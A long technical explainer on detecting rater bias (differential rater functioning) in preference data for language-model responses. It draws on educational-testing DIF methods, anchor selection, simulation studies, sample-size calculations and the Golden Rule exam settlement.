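Reliability may also differ between prompt types, perhaps because raters disagree more about medical answers. If it is 0.8 for coding responses and 0.5 for medical ones, a rise of one logit in the estimate corresponds to 0.8 logits of real quality on coding prompts but only 0.5 on medical prompts. A fair rater will then show roughly those same sensitivities, which looks like a lack of medical knowledge. This happens even when both types have the same average quality. An analyst who finds non-uniform DRF should therefore check the reliabilities before attributing it to the rater.

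### What the verdicts cannot identify

Suppose noise were no problem, and a very large panel had judged every response. The verdicts would still fit more than one account of the raters. To see why, choose any number c, and add it to the quality of every medical response and to d(j, medical), every rater's extra severity on medical prompts. In the logit of acceptance, c cancels:

[q(n) + c] − s(j) − [d(j, medical) + c] = q(n) − s(j) − d(j, medical)

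The predicted verdicts stay the same. Each response belongs to only one prompt type, so the verdicts on coding prompts do not constrain c. A panel that is half a logit harsher on medical prompts therefore produces the same data as a fair panel judging medical responses that are half a logit worse.

Educational tests have the same problem, because each examinee also belongs to only one group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, note that a shift of this kind is the only ambiguity in their DIF model when the test has at least three items and both groups are very large. One sound piece of outside evidence would remove that ambiguity.

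Consider raters A, B and C, whose severities on medical prompts really shift by −0.2, −0.2 and +0.4 logits. The table shows three accounts that fit their verdicts equally well:

| Assumption | Shift of A | Shift of B | Shift of C | Quality of the medical responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shifts average zero | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 | As estimated |
| A and B did not shift | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.2 higher |
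| C did not shift | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 lower |

If no rater has any general severity, the first row predicts that A and B accept 55% of medical responses of quality 0 and C accepts 40%. The other rows predict the same rates, although only the gap of 0.6 logits between C and the other two is the same in every row. We cannot tell from the verdicts whether C became harsher or A and B became more lenient.

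The choice of anchor has practical consequences. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) gives a hypothetical example of three arithmetic problems that pupils take at the end of primary school and at the start of secondary school. The difficulty of one problem, a subtraction, changes relative to the other two. An analyst could use those two as the anchor because they are the majority. Curriculum experts might prefer the subtraction because it is the only problem that both groups should find easy. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but half of the secondary pupils pass the test with one anchor and about 10% pass with the other. Similarly, if a developer shows users only medical answers above a quality threshold, the choice between A and C as the anchor could change how many answers qualify.

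Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that DIF is a property of pairs of items, not of single items. Their test estimates the difference in difficulty between two items separately in each group and asks whether it changes. For raters, the statistic is

z = [gap in severity on medical prompts − gap in severity on coding prompts] / standard error

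If A and C each judged 200 responses of each type, every severity would have a standard error of about 0.15, as in the earlier Rasch example. The change in the gap would have a standard error of 0.30, so the 0.6-logit change gives z = 2.0, just past the 5% threshold. The statistic is the same whichever rater the analyst uses to fix the scale. But the test needs a lot of data. In Bechger and Maris's simulations, samples of fewer than 500 people per group were too small to detect even moderate changes.

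The matrix of results for all pairs of raters might show clusters, which are sets of raters whose severities keep the same distances from one another on both prompt types. A and B form one cluster, and C forms another alone. Bechger and colleagues suggest that clusters of items measure different abilities, and that the relation between those abilities differs between the groups. Clusters of raters might similarly reflect different ideas of quality. For example, A and B may reward kindness while C rewards accuracy, and medical responses may be kinder than they are accurate. The analyst would have to read the responses to find out, because the matrix shows only that the clusters exist.

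### A bias that every rater shares

The same ambiguity affects the weight raters give to length when they choose between two responses. In the earlier example, a rater who added 0.8 logits for length chose the longer response 57% of the time, even though it was worse by 0.5 logits. If every rater does this on medical prompts, a Bradley-Terry model estimates the quality gap as +0.3, and the worse response appears better. Unbiased raters judging a real gap of +0.3 would make the same choices, so no test flags anyone, and adding raters would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

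Now suppose that one of five raters ignores length, and that nobody favours length on coding prompts. Compared with the average of the other four, the unbiased rater appears biased against length by 0.8 logits, which is large enough for category C. Each of the biased raters appears to favour length by only 0.2 logits, because three of the four raters in the comparison have the same bias. A developer who dismissed the flagged rater would lose the only one who judges medical answers without this bias.

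The software package *aiDIF* compares the DIF in human scoring of a test with the DIF in AI scoring. According to its documentation, an item can have large DIF under both kinds of scoring but show no difference between them if the AI system reproduces the human pattern. Likewise, an analyst who finds no difference in DIF between a model rater and human raters can conclude that their biases are similar, but not that they are unbiased.

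A loss of sensitivity can also go unnoticed if all the raters share it. Quality affects a choice through a × [q(A) − q(B)], so halving a for the whole panel has the same effect as halving every gap in quality. If nobody on the panel knows any medicine, their verdicts will look like those of competent raters judging medical responses that hardly differ in quality. Bechger and Maris show that verdicts identify only the ratio of one item's discrimination to another's, so the analyst can learn that one rater lost more sensitivity than another, but not how much either lost.

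### Choosing an anchor

An anchor supplies the missing number c by assumption. The table gives the shifts that several rules would report for A, B and C, ignoring sampling error:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each rater with the average of the other two | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Make the total size of the shifts as small as possible | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Make the shifts as unequal in size as possible | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
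| Give less weight to outlying raters, with none beyond 1 logit | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.45 |
| Trust outside evidence that C did not shift | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The first rule is the all-others method, which tests each item with all the remaining items as the anchor. According to Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, the method assumes that DIF is balanced, so that items favouring one group cancel those favouring the other. The number of biased raters does not matter if their shifts cancel. If most of the shifts go in the same direction, the false alarm rate rises sharply, because the anchor has shifted too and the unbiased raters appear to have shifted the other way.

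A common remedy is to use the all-others tests only to choose a smaller anchor. Kolbe and Jorgensen (2018), in *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items*, describe a rule by Woods that ranks items and keeps those with the weakest evidence of DIF. Woods recommended an anchor of about 10% to 20% of the items, which would be two to four raters from a panel of 20 but only one from a panel of five. In Kolbe and Jorgensen's simulations, this rule seldom let items with DIF into the anchor, even in small samples. It did better than a procedure that started with every item in the anchor and removed them step by step. The ranking can still be wrong if the initial tests are badly distorted.

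### Purification

Purification starts with all items in the anchor, removes those that the test flags, and repeats the test until the set stops changing. It works well when a few raters stand out from the rest. It works less well when one large shift distorts the initial comparison, as in this panel of five:

| Real shift on medical prompts | Shift compared with the average of the other four |
|---|---|
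| 0 (three raters) | −0.63 each |
| +0.5 (one rater) | 0 |
| +2.0 (one rater) | +1.88 |

The rater with a shift of 0.5 appears perfectly fair, while the three sound raters appear lenient. Chen and colleagues call these effects masking and swamping. If the analyst removes every rater whose apparent shift exceeds 0.4 logits, only the rater with the shift of 0.5 remains in the anchor. Removing one rater at a time is slower but safer. If the analyst removes only the most extreme rater and repeats the test, the sound raters appear lenient by 0.17 logits, and the remaining biased rater appears harsh by 0.5.

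The same thing can happen with real data. Bechger and Maris analysed the answers of 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers to six test questions, comparing trainees with vocational schooling to those who had come straight from secondary school. Three standard methods all flagged questions 14, 16, 22 and 24. With questions 14 and 16 removed, all three flagged question 3 instead of 22 and 24. In the pairwise analysis, the questions appear to form three clusters: question 3 alone, questions 14 and 16, and questions 20, 22 and 24. This may explain the change in results, because removing one cluster changes which of the others looks normal.

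In another of their examples, 12-year-olds took 15 figure puzzles either on paper or on a computer. Purification with a likelihood-ratio test flagged seven puzzles, but the pairwise analysis placed four of them in one cluster and three in another, and many of the seven had the same relative difficulties on paper and on computer. A list of seven faulty puzzles would have hidden this pattern, and a list of faulty raters could similarly hide a disagreement between two groups of raters in preference data.

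Purification also makes the final p-values unreliable. Chen and colleagues explain that the procedure reuses the same data to choose the anchor and to test items against it, and that the final test does not account for uncertainty in that choice. An analyst with enough data can choose the anchor on one half of the prompts and test the raters on the other half. This makes the p-values more reliable but does not correct a poorly chosen anchor.

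Lee, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning*, propose a more cautious procedure. They first remove items that show strong evidence of DIF, relaxing the criterion if it flags nothing. Then they test the remaining items with a criterion that flags DIF readily, and use only the items that pass as anchors. They reason that an anchor does not need every sound item, so wrongly excluding a few does less harm than including a biased one. The procedure suits a panel of 20 or more raters better than a panel of five, which has few raters to spare. It begins with every item as an anchor, so it still depends on the biased items being too few or too varied to distort the first comparison.

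### Minimal-norm, lasso, inequality and robust methods

Other methods look for the value of c that gives the most plausible set of shifts. Let d(j) be rater j's shift in any one of the equivalent solutions. Chen and colleagues choose the c that minimises the sum of the absolute shifts,

Σ |d(j) − c|

If all raters are equally sensitive to quality, this c is the median of the shifts. For A, B and C, the sum is 0.6 if A and B are the anchor, 0.8 if the shifts average zero, and 1.2 if C is the anchor. If raters differ in sensitivity, the more sensitive ones get more weight.

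The method finds the right solution whenever more than half of the raters are unbiased and all are equally sensitive. It may succeed with fewer unbiased raters if the biased ones shift in both directions. In a panel of seven with shifts of −0.5, −0.3, 0, 0, 0, +0.4 and +0.8, the median is 0 although only three raters are unbiased. If the biased raters all shift in the same direction, as in 0, 0, 0, +0.3, +0.5, +0.8 and +1.1, the median is 0.3 and the three unbiased raters appear lenient. Unlike purification, the method produces valid confidence intervals and p-values for each item when its assumption holds.

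Lasso methods penalize the total size of the shifts, as the mixture model of Wallin and colleagues does. All values of c fit equally well, so the penalty determines which one is chosen. Wallin and colleagues set the penalty's strength with a criterion that balances fit against the number of non-zero shifts, then refit the selected model without the penalty. They explain that the penalty biases the estimates, which prevents lasso methods from giving valid p-values, and describe the method of Chen and colleagues as a limiting case that avoids this problem. Like the minimal-norm method, the lasso relies on relatively few raters being biased.

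Strobl and colleagues object that a total can be large either because many items have a little DIF or because a few have a lot. They instead use the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. The index is high when a few people own nearly everything, and here it is high when a few items have nearly all the DIF. If |d| is the size of a rater's shift after subtracting c, r is its rank from smallest to largest, and m is the number of raters, then

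Gini = 2 × Σ(r × |d|) / (m × Σ|d|) − (m + 1)/m

For A, B and C, the Gini index is 0.67 with A and B as the anchor and 0.33 with C as the anchor. In the panel of seven where the median failed, the index is 0.57 at c = 0 and 0.36 at c = 0.3, so it correctly identifies the three sound raters. In that panel, it favors raters who agree exactly, even if they are a minority, but it would also favor biased raters who agreed with one another. If three of five raters shift by 0.6 and the other two do not, both the index and the median wrongly identify the three biased raters as sound.

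Plotting the Gini index against c is useful because a second peak may reveal another cluster of items. For a panel of raters, two peaks of similar height would suggest that the data support two accounts almost equally well, and that the higher peak could easily be the wrong choice.

Robust scaling, which Halpin proposed in 2024 and *aiDIF* uses, estimates c as a weighted average of the shifts. The weight of a rater falls as the distance r from the current estimate grows:

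weight = [1 − (r/k)²]² if r is less than k, and 0 otherwise

The calculation repeats until the estimate stops changing. The result depends on the cut-off k. If k is 0.5 logits and the calculation starts at the median, C has no weight and the method reports shifts of 0, 0 and +0.6. If k is 1 logit, C still has some weight and the shifts are −0.15, −0.15 and +0.45. According to the *aiDIF* documentation, the method assumes that most items are free of the effect under study.

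In testing, it is fairly plausible that most items are unbiased, because specialists have usually reviewed them before anyone analyses them. Chen and colleagues add that a testing programme can only revise or replace a small number of items, so it has to assume that most are sound. But Strobl and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm either this assumption or the assumption of balanced DIF from real test data. Bechger and Maris call it an opinion that DIF items are a minority. They report Norman Verhelst's observation that an item with DIF in one test may have none in another test where items like it are the majority.

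The assumption seems weaker for raters. Annotators from one vendor may have had the same training, and language models may have learned from similar preference data, so their shifts are unlikely to be independent. Five judges built on related models may provide little more evidence about what is normal than one judge would. A small panel adds to the problem, because sampling error alone can make two of three raters appear to agree. Repeating the analysis with several anchors is therefore worthwhile. If the choice of anchor changes which rater looks biased, the analyst should report the gap between the raters and leave open which of them shifted.

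### Camilli's objection to internal criteria

In a 1993 chapter, Gregory Camilli argued against using internal criteria, such as the total score on the same test, to look for item bias. Bechger and colleagues credit Camilli with describing DIF as "ipsative", meaning that each item's result is relative to the other items in the same test. If every question is unfair to a group by the same amount, the group's total scores fall by a corresponding amount. The analyst then matches the group's members with less able people from the other group, and every question looks fair. Bechger and colleagues quote Scheuneman, who wrote in 1981 that the average bias "appears as part of the apparent differences between groups". The analyst can detect only the variation around that average.

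One reply is that DIF analysis was meant to flag unusual items, not to prove fairness. Shepard, Camilli and Averill (1981), in *Comparison of Procedures for Detecting Test-Item Bias*, describe the techniques as ways to identify items that are deviant in the context of the other items. The results can also raise questions about the whole test. Camilli recalls a study in which mathematics word problems were systematically harder for African American examinees than plain calculations. The finding did not show that the word problems were unfair, but it gave the test's developers a reason to decide how many a mathematics test should contain. A split between raters who reward warmth and those who reward accuracy could lead developers to make a similar decision about medical advice.

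This reply defends a limited use of DIF but concedes the main point, that a developer cannot use a screen for unusual raters to find out whether a whole panel favours long medical answers. Bechger and Maris's pairwise test avoids claims that the data cannot support, but it does not answer that question either.

The other reply is to use a criterion from outside the test, as Shepard, Camilli and Averill did when they recalculated their bias measures for the Lorge-Thorndike intelligence tests. An external criterion may have its own faults. College grades are an obvious criterion for an admissions test, but Camilli cites a review in which predictions correlated with first-year grades at only about 0.5 on average. Grades may also reflect unequal access to good schooling, or teachers' bias. An external criterion therefore replaces one assumption about equal ability with another, though the test's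 own bias cannot distort the new one.

The objection is stronger for preference data because raters are more likely than test questions to share a bias. But it is also easier to answer, because a developer can write a response with a known fault or choose questions with answers that can be checked, whereas a testing company cannot create an examinee of known ability.

Suppose the analyst builds 100 medical pairs and 100 coding pairs in which both responses have the same content, but one is longer only because it repeats itself. If a rater favours length by 0.8 logits on medical prompts and not at all on coding prompts, the estimated difference between the prompt types has a standard error of about 0.3, so it would usually be significant. Treating the two responses as equally good favours the padded one, which is probably slightly worse, so any preference for it is hard to defend. The ordinary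 data give the differences between raters' shifts, so once the analyst knows one rater's shift, the others can be calculated. It would still be safer to have several raters judge the built pairs, and to include the kinds of medical prompt that matter most, since a shift measured on questions about drug doses may not hold for a frightened user who asks about a lump.

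## Simulation studies of detection

Nobody knows the true bias of a real rater, so researchers cannot use ordinary preference data to measure how often a test misses bias or flags an unbiased rater. In a simulation, they set the bias. They choose the quality of each response and the severity of each rater, make some raters harsher on medical prompts, and generate the verdicts at random from those values. They then run the test on many such datasets. The share of biased raters that the test flags is its detection rate, or power, and the share of unbiased raters that it flags is its false-positive rate. At the 5% significance level, the false-positive rate should be about 5%.

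These rates apply to bias of the form simulated, and real bias may be less uniform. In *Differential Rater Functioning*, Engelhard quotes Wright's remark that bias against a group is never uniformly present among its members. Similarly, a rater may be harsh on only some medical prompts. Suppose a rater normally accepts half of all responses but is one logit harsher when the user sounds frightened, which happens in 30% of medical prompts. The rater then accepts 43% of medical responses, which looks like a shift of only 0.28 logits. A simulation that made the rater one logit harsher on every medical prompt would greatly overstate the chance of detecting this bias.

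Wind and Guo (2019) point out in *Exploring the Combined Effects of Rater Misfit and Differential Rater Functioning* that real raters can also have several faults at once. A simulation also makes a method look better than it is if the analyst fits the same model that generated the data. Montoya (2024) recommends a preregistered plan to test detection when the analyst's model is wrong, in *Developing differential item functioning (DIF) testing methods for use in forced-choice assessments*. Forced-choice questionnaires are close to preference data, so the results would be useful here.

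### Bias that reverses direction

A rater who is too lenient on bad medical answers and too harsh on good ones can pass a Mantel-Haenszel test. Simulations show how often this happens under less idealized conditions.

Penfield simulated a 40-question test in which one question was equally difficult for both groups but separated strong from weak examinees more sharply in one of them. Penfield varied the size of the bias, the group sizes, the difference in ability and the type of question, and generated 1,000 datasets for each of 240 combinations. The conditions were nearly the same as in *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* (Narayanan and Swaminathan, 1996), so Penfield could compare the results with that paper's results for logistic regression. The table gives detection rates averaged over the other conditions, with the corresponding kind of rater in brackets.

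| Question with crossing DIF | Mantel-Haenszel | Mantel-Haenszel with Breslow-Day | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, high discrimination (lenient rater) | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| Medium, low discrimination (moderate rater) | 8% | 39% | 44% |
| Medium, high discrimination (moderate rater) | 15% | 58% | 70% |
| Hard, low discrimination (severe rater) | 56% | 49% | 48% |

When the groups were equally able, Mantel-Haenszel detected only 6% to 7% of the biased questions of medium difficulty, which is about its false positive rate. It did well on easy questions because the two groups' curves cross far below the average ability. Most examinees are above the crossing point, where the same group always has the advantage, so the DIF looks almost uniform. A lenient rater's curves would likewise cross at a quality that few responses fall below. Mantel-Haenszel alone is therefore least reliable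 for a rater who accepts about half of the responses.

Logistic regression detected slightly more of the biased questions overall than the combined rule, but it flagged about 9% of the unbiased questions, compared with 4% for the combined rule. According to Penfield, a significance level of about 2.5% would lower logistic regression's false-positive rate to 5%. The same change lowered the power of the table-based tests by about ten percentage points, so the combined rule might detect more than logistic regression when their false-positive rates are similar.

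Rogers and Swaminathan found fewer problems with logistic regression. Its test statistic followed the expected distribution in nearly all their conditions, except with very difficult and highly discriminating items. In preference data, the equivalent of such an item is a rater who accepts only the very best responses. For that rater, it would be safer to shuffle the prompt-type labels among responses of similar quality and count how often the shuffled labels produce a result as large as the observed one.

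Differences in ability between groups probably explain some of the extra false positives. *Modification of the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression DIF procedures* (DeMars, 2009) applied SIBTEST's correction for unreliable matching scores to both methods. The correction reduced the excess false positives for Mantel-Haenszel and for the logistic test of uniform DIF, but not for the logistic test of non-uniform DIF. An apparent loss of sensitivity on medical prompts (non-uniform DIF) therefore needs more checking than an apparent preference for length (uniform DIF).

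The problem would be worse in preference data, where a response may have only five ratings, compared with the 40 questions Penfield's examinees answered. When average quality differs by one logit, matching on five ratings produces the false shift of 0.23 logits calculated earlier. With this shift, a test at the 5% level would flag an unbiased rater about 30% of the time with 300 judgments of each prompt type, and about 70% of the time with 1,000.

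### When few raters judge each response

Essay scoring has the same shortage of ratings. Wind and Ge explain that most scoring programmes collect only one or two ratings of each performance. The programmes connect raters through some shared performances or through multiple-choice questions that the students also answer. Wind and Ge could still detect DRF in simulations of such designs, but the sensitivity of the indices varied between designs.

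The choice of links therefore deserves thought before the ratings begin. Wind and Jones (2019), in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, compared three arrangements: systematic links between raters, a set of anchor performances, and a spiral design that rotates the raters across the work. They could detect severity, leniency and overuse of the middle scores with all three, but sensitivity depended on the design, the type of effect and the share of raters who had it. These effects did not vary between groups of students, so the study is better evidence about links than about DRF.

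Detecting DRF requires links between raters within each prompt type. If two raters share 100 coding responses but no medical ones, we can compare their severity on coding prompts but can't tell how the gap changes on medical prompts. A simple design would give every rater the same set of medical and coding responses, mixed in with their other work.

Detection also depends on the method of analysis. *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) compared the many-facet Rasch model with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among sources such as students and raters. Both gave information about the quality of sparse ratings, but centrality and bias were easier to detect with the Rasch approach. We would expect this, since an estimate of the total variation among raters does not identify the rater responsible for it.

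If the data were collected without enough links, analysts can try to fix this with group anchoring, which puts separate groups on a common scale by assuming that they have the same average. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested the method in simulations and on 13 raters' scores for 75 musical performances by high-school students. Its estimates of the students' ability correlated with those from a fully linked design about as well as estimates from partly linked designs did, especially in larger samples. Estimates for the raters were less stable, and according to the study, the method may not be appropriate for evaluating severity.

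For preference data, this suggests that group anchoring may help to rank responses but is a poor basis for accusing a rater of bias. It assumes that the groups being compared have about the same average quality. This is reasonable for different raters' shares of medical responses if a developer assigns them at random, but not for medical and coding responses, because prompt types are not randomly assigned.

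Outside measures used as links can themselves be biased. *Detecting Rater Bias in Mixed-Format Assessments* (2024) examined tests that combine multiple-choice questions with rater-scored work and found some interaction between DIF in the questions and DRF in the ratings, which varied with the design. If a rater is 0.5 logits harsher on medical prompts and the outside measure of quality is 0.3 logits too low for medical responses, the rater appears only 0.2 logits harsher. With 350 judgments of each type, the chance of detecting the bias then falls from about 90% to 26%.

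A general check for unusual ratings cannot replace a test of a particular prompt type. *Detecting rater bias using a person-fit statistic* simulated raters filling in checklists in a performance examination and tried to detect biased raters with a statistic that measures how well a set of scores fits the model. Detection reached 90% for severe raters when the simulation altered more than half of their checklist, but was only about 15% for lenient raters with 10% bias. A rater biased only on medical prompts, which make up one twentieth of the data, is closer to the second case.

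### Artificial DRF

We have seen that one badly biased rater can make sound raters look biased the other way. Testing specialists call these false results artificial DRF. Suppose four raters behave the same way on all prompts, while a fifth is 1.5 logits harsher on medical ones. The average shift is 0.3 logits, so a model that compares each rater with the panel average gives these results:

| Rater | Real shift in severity | Shift from the panel average | Shift after separating the fifth rater |
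|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four sound raters | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Fifth rater | +1.5 | +1.2 | +1.5 |

With 200 judgments of each type, the four unbiased raters' apparent leniency has a z of about −1.5, and the test would not flag most of them. With 1,000, z is about −3.4, and the test would usually flag all four. The test may therefore flag all five raters when only one is biased.

Fewer ratings per response can make the distortion larger. If the fifth rater always works with the same partner, the model can compare only the two of them on their medical responses. It divides the gap of 1.5 logits equally, so the partner appears 0.75 logits too lenient and the biased rater 0.75 logits too harsh. It is impossible to tell from their ratings alone which of them changed. If partners rotate, the other raters agree with one another but not with the fifth, which helps identify the fifth as the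 biased rater.

Wind adapted a sequential procedure from DIF research to separate true DRF from artificial DRF. The underlying idea, which *Semi-automated Rasch analysis with differential item functioning* attributes to Andrich and Hagquist, is to deal with the largest effect first. For raters, the steps are:

1. Fit the model and find the rater with the largest shift.
2. Treat that rater as two raters, one for coding prompts and one for medical prompts.
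3. Fit the model again and test the remaining raters.
4. Stop when no remaining shift is significant.

In the example, the four sound raters no longer appear lenient after the first split. The split rater's verdicts stop affecting the comparison between prompt types but still help rank the medical responses against one another, which is an advantage over discarding the rater's data.

Wind applied the procedure to a writing assessment and to simulated data. It changed the conclusions about which raters had DRF in both, and it was more accurate across various rating designs in the simulations. Like the methods for choosing an anchor, it can still misidentify raters when most of the panel shares a bias, because an unbiased rater may then appear to have the largest shift.

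A two-stage procedure is most useful when bias is fairly common. In *Effect of Sample Size, Number of Biased Items, and Magnitude of Bias*, Miller and Oshima found that the second stage produced few false positives, but it improved detection of biased items only when the bias was not small and 20% or 40% of the test was biased. One biased item has little effect on the average of a long test. Similarly, in a panel of 50 raters, a shift of 1.5 logits by one rater would move the average by only 0.03 logits. Panels of AI raters are often much smaller, and one biased rater in a panel of five makes up 20% of the panel.

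### How many judgments a test needs

Before collecting data, an analyst can calculate how many judgments a test would need. Let p₁ be the rate at which a rater chooses the longer response on coding prompts, and p₂ the rate on medical prompts of comparable quality. If d is the difference between the two rates in logits and the rater judges n pairs of each type, the standard error of the estimated difference is

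SE = √{[1/(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(p₂(1 − p₂))] / n}

For 80% power at the 5% level, d has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 places 80% of the estimates above it. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [1/(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(p₂(1 − p₂))] / d²

Suppose we want to detect a shift of 0.43 logits (a delta of 1.0), from 50% on coding prompts to about 61% on medical prompts. The term in square brackets is then 8.19, and n is 7.84 × 8.19 / 0.43², or about 350 judgments on each type of prompt.

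If an audit involves 150 tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.59. The table shows how this and other conditions affect the requirement:

| Condition | Judgments needed from one rater |
|---|---|
| One test, choices near even | 350 of each type |
| 150 tests with a Bonferroni correction | 870 of each type |
| One test, longer response chosen 90% of the time on coding prompts | 1,150 of each type |
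| One test, medical prompts are one in twenty | 190 medical and 3,600 coding |

The last row shows why a large dataset may still have little power. Most of its judgments concern coding prompts, and having many of these does not compensate for having few medical ones. Penfield's simulations showed the same pattern. When the groups were equally able, the combined rule detected 71% of the biased questions with two groups of 500, but only 58% with groups of 1,000 and 200, even though the second design had more examinees in total.

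The figure of 350 is similar to an earlier result for uniform DIF. Narayanan and Swaminathan (1994), in *Performance of the Mantel-Haenszel and simultaneous item bias procedures*, studied 1,296 simulated conditions and found that 300 examinees per group gave both procedures sufficient power. But 350 is close to a minimum for a shift of this size. Matching on quality includes pairs in which one response is obviously better, and these are less informative because most raters choose the same way. In the first Mantel-Haenszel example, where the rates ranged from 20% to 88%, the rater would have needed about 450 judgments of each type.

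The calculation also assumes we know the quality of each pair. Suppose instead that we have only two raters' accept-or-reject verdicts on the same responses, and they disagree on 40% of them. Only the disagreements help estimate the gap in severity between the raters. We would need about 850 shared responses of each type to detect a change of 0.43 logits in that gap.

Human annotators rarely supply so much data. The MultiPref dataset, for example, has only about 136 judgments per annotator. Even if half of these concerned medical prompts and half coding prompts, a test would detect a shift of 0.43 logits only 24% of the time. The shift would have to be about one logit for the test to have 80% power. If only one prompt in twenty were medical, a typical annotator would have judged about seven medical prompts.

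Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. With 68 judgments of each type, an estimate has to exceed about 0.68 logits to be significant, so every rater whom the test correctly flags for a real shift of 0.43 logits will appear to have a shift at least 1.5 times as large. An analyst should collect more data before using such an estimate to correct the rater's verdicts.

Language models can easily make thousands of judgments, but a study still needs enough different prompts. With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier clustering example, the requirement rises from 350 to 630 judgments of each type, or 126 prompts.

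### Pooling raters and borrowing strength

When individual annotators have too few judgments to test separately, an analyst can estimate their average bias instead. Suppose 20 annotators each judge 68 pairs of each type, and their true shifts on medical prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The standard error of the average shift is then about 0.14 logits, and a test has nearly 90% power to detect an average shift of 0.43 logits. Most of the error comes from differences between annotators, so recruiting more annotators would help more than collecting more judgments from each.

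This may be all a developer needs to know before training a reward model on all annotators' choices. But it does not identify which annotators are biased, and opposite biases can cancel out in the average.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling the annotators and testing each one separately. It estimates how much the annotators vary and pulls each annotator's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the annotator has made fewer judgments. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* applies this approach to large-scale performance assessment. *Unfolding the network of peer grades* proposes using information from several assignments to make the grades students give one another more accurate. Similarly, an analysis of preference data could use an annotator's behaviour on legal and financial prompts to improve the estimate of their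 bias on medical prompts, if the biases tend to occur together.

With the same standard deviation of 0.5 logits, suppose the panel's average shift is 0.2 and one annotator's own data suggest a shift of 1.0. The table shows what a simple hierarchical model would report:

| Annotator's judgments | Weight on the annotator's own data | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|
| 68 medical, 68 coding | 0.67 | 0.74 |
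| 7 medical, 129 coding | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The second estimate mostly reflects the other annotators. This is sensible if the extreme result was due to chance, but it would hide an annotator who really is unusual. Using information from the other annotators reduces the average error across a panel, so it is better suited to adjusting everyone's verdicts than to finding a single bad rater.

A developer who can still reach the annotators could use the hierarchical estimates to pick out the most suspicious cases, collect new judgments only for those, and test only the new data. Following up five of 150 combinations of rater and prompt type would need a Bonferroni correction for only five tests, which would reduce the new judgments needed per case from 870 of each type to about 520.

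## What educational testing learned from using these methods

Simulations show how often a statistical test detects a known bias, but not whether anyone can explain why it flagged a question or what happens when an organisation acts on the result. Testing organisations have faced both problems since the 1980s, sometimes in court. Their records are informative but often partisan, because many of the people who wrote them worked for one side of a dispute.

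### The Golden Rule settlement

In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the Illinois exam for insurance agents sued ETS, which had written the exam, and the state's insurance director. They claimed that the exam discriminated against Black candidates. The two sides settled in November 1984. Toch (1984) reported in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* that Golden Rule called the settlement "precedent-setting", while ETS said it had "zero legal significance".

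Under the settlement, ETS had to choose questions by the raw difference between Black and white candidates' correct-answer rates. In each content area, it had to prefer questions that at least 40% of each group answered correctly and on which the two rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points, starting with the smallest differences. It could use other questions only when these ran out. According to *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989), the limits allowed for sampling error. If 1,000 candidates had answered a question and one in ten was Black, the limit in practice was about 20 points.

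This rule ignores what each candidate knows. Suppose a developer applied it to raters by preferring those whose acceptance rates differed least between coding and medical prompts. In the table, every coding response has a quality of 0.5 and every medical response has a quality of −0.5. The raters have a severity of −1, except that the third has a severity of −1.5 on medical prompts.

| Rater | Accepted, coding | Accepted, medical | Difference | DRF |
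|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination of 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 points | None |
| Discrimination of 0.5 | 68% | 56% | 12 points | None |
| Discrimination of 2, more lenient on medical prompts | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 1 logit |

The developer would choose the biased rater first, then the rater who barely notices quality, and would reject the best of the three. Linn and Drasgow (1987) found similar faults when they applied the procedure to SAT questions in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*. It was ineffective at detecting biased questions and might make tests less reliable and less valid.

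Shapiro and colleagues, who had been Golden Rule's consultant and lawyers, reply that the settlement requires no assumption about bias. They argue that if two questions test the same material at the same level, it is fairer to use the one with the smaller difference. That is reasonable when the questions are otherwise equal, but questions on the same topic can differ in discrimination, as the raters in the table do.

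In 1985, 83% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. By 1987, Black pass rates on the general part of the life and health exams had risen significantly among candidates with similar education (z = 4.5), while white pass rates had hardly changed (z = −0.7). This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the candidates or the exam may have contributed.

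The data on individual questions suggest a smaller effect. The average gap per question between white and Black candidates ranged from 8.5 to 13.3 percentage points on six older versions of the life exam. It was about 10 points on the first two versions built under the settlement and 6.8 on a later one. The questions correlated with total scores about as well as before. But ETS still required a minimum correlation, which would have excluded many of the poor questions that the settlement's rule favoured.

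ETS's president later called approving the settlement a mistake. In 1987 ETS began using DIF statistics on insurance exams outside Illinois and on tests for teachers. ETS compared candidates with the same total score and sent flagged questions to reviewers. Shapiro and colleagues objected that the total score might itself be biased (the circularity problem discussed earlier) and that the reviewers had no clear standard for judging the flagged questions. The second objection also applies to preference data. A developer can address it by setting, before the analysis, the size of DRF that will lead to retraining a rater or discarding verdicts.

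Shapiro and colleagues also describe how ordinary quality control can increase bias. In their example, 20 of 100 questions favour one group. Test developers tend to reuse the questions that correlate best with the total score, and these may be the biased ones, because they share something besides the skill being tested. Each new version of the test would then be more biased than the last.

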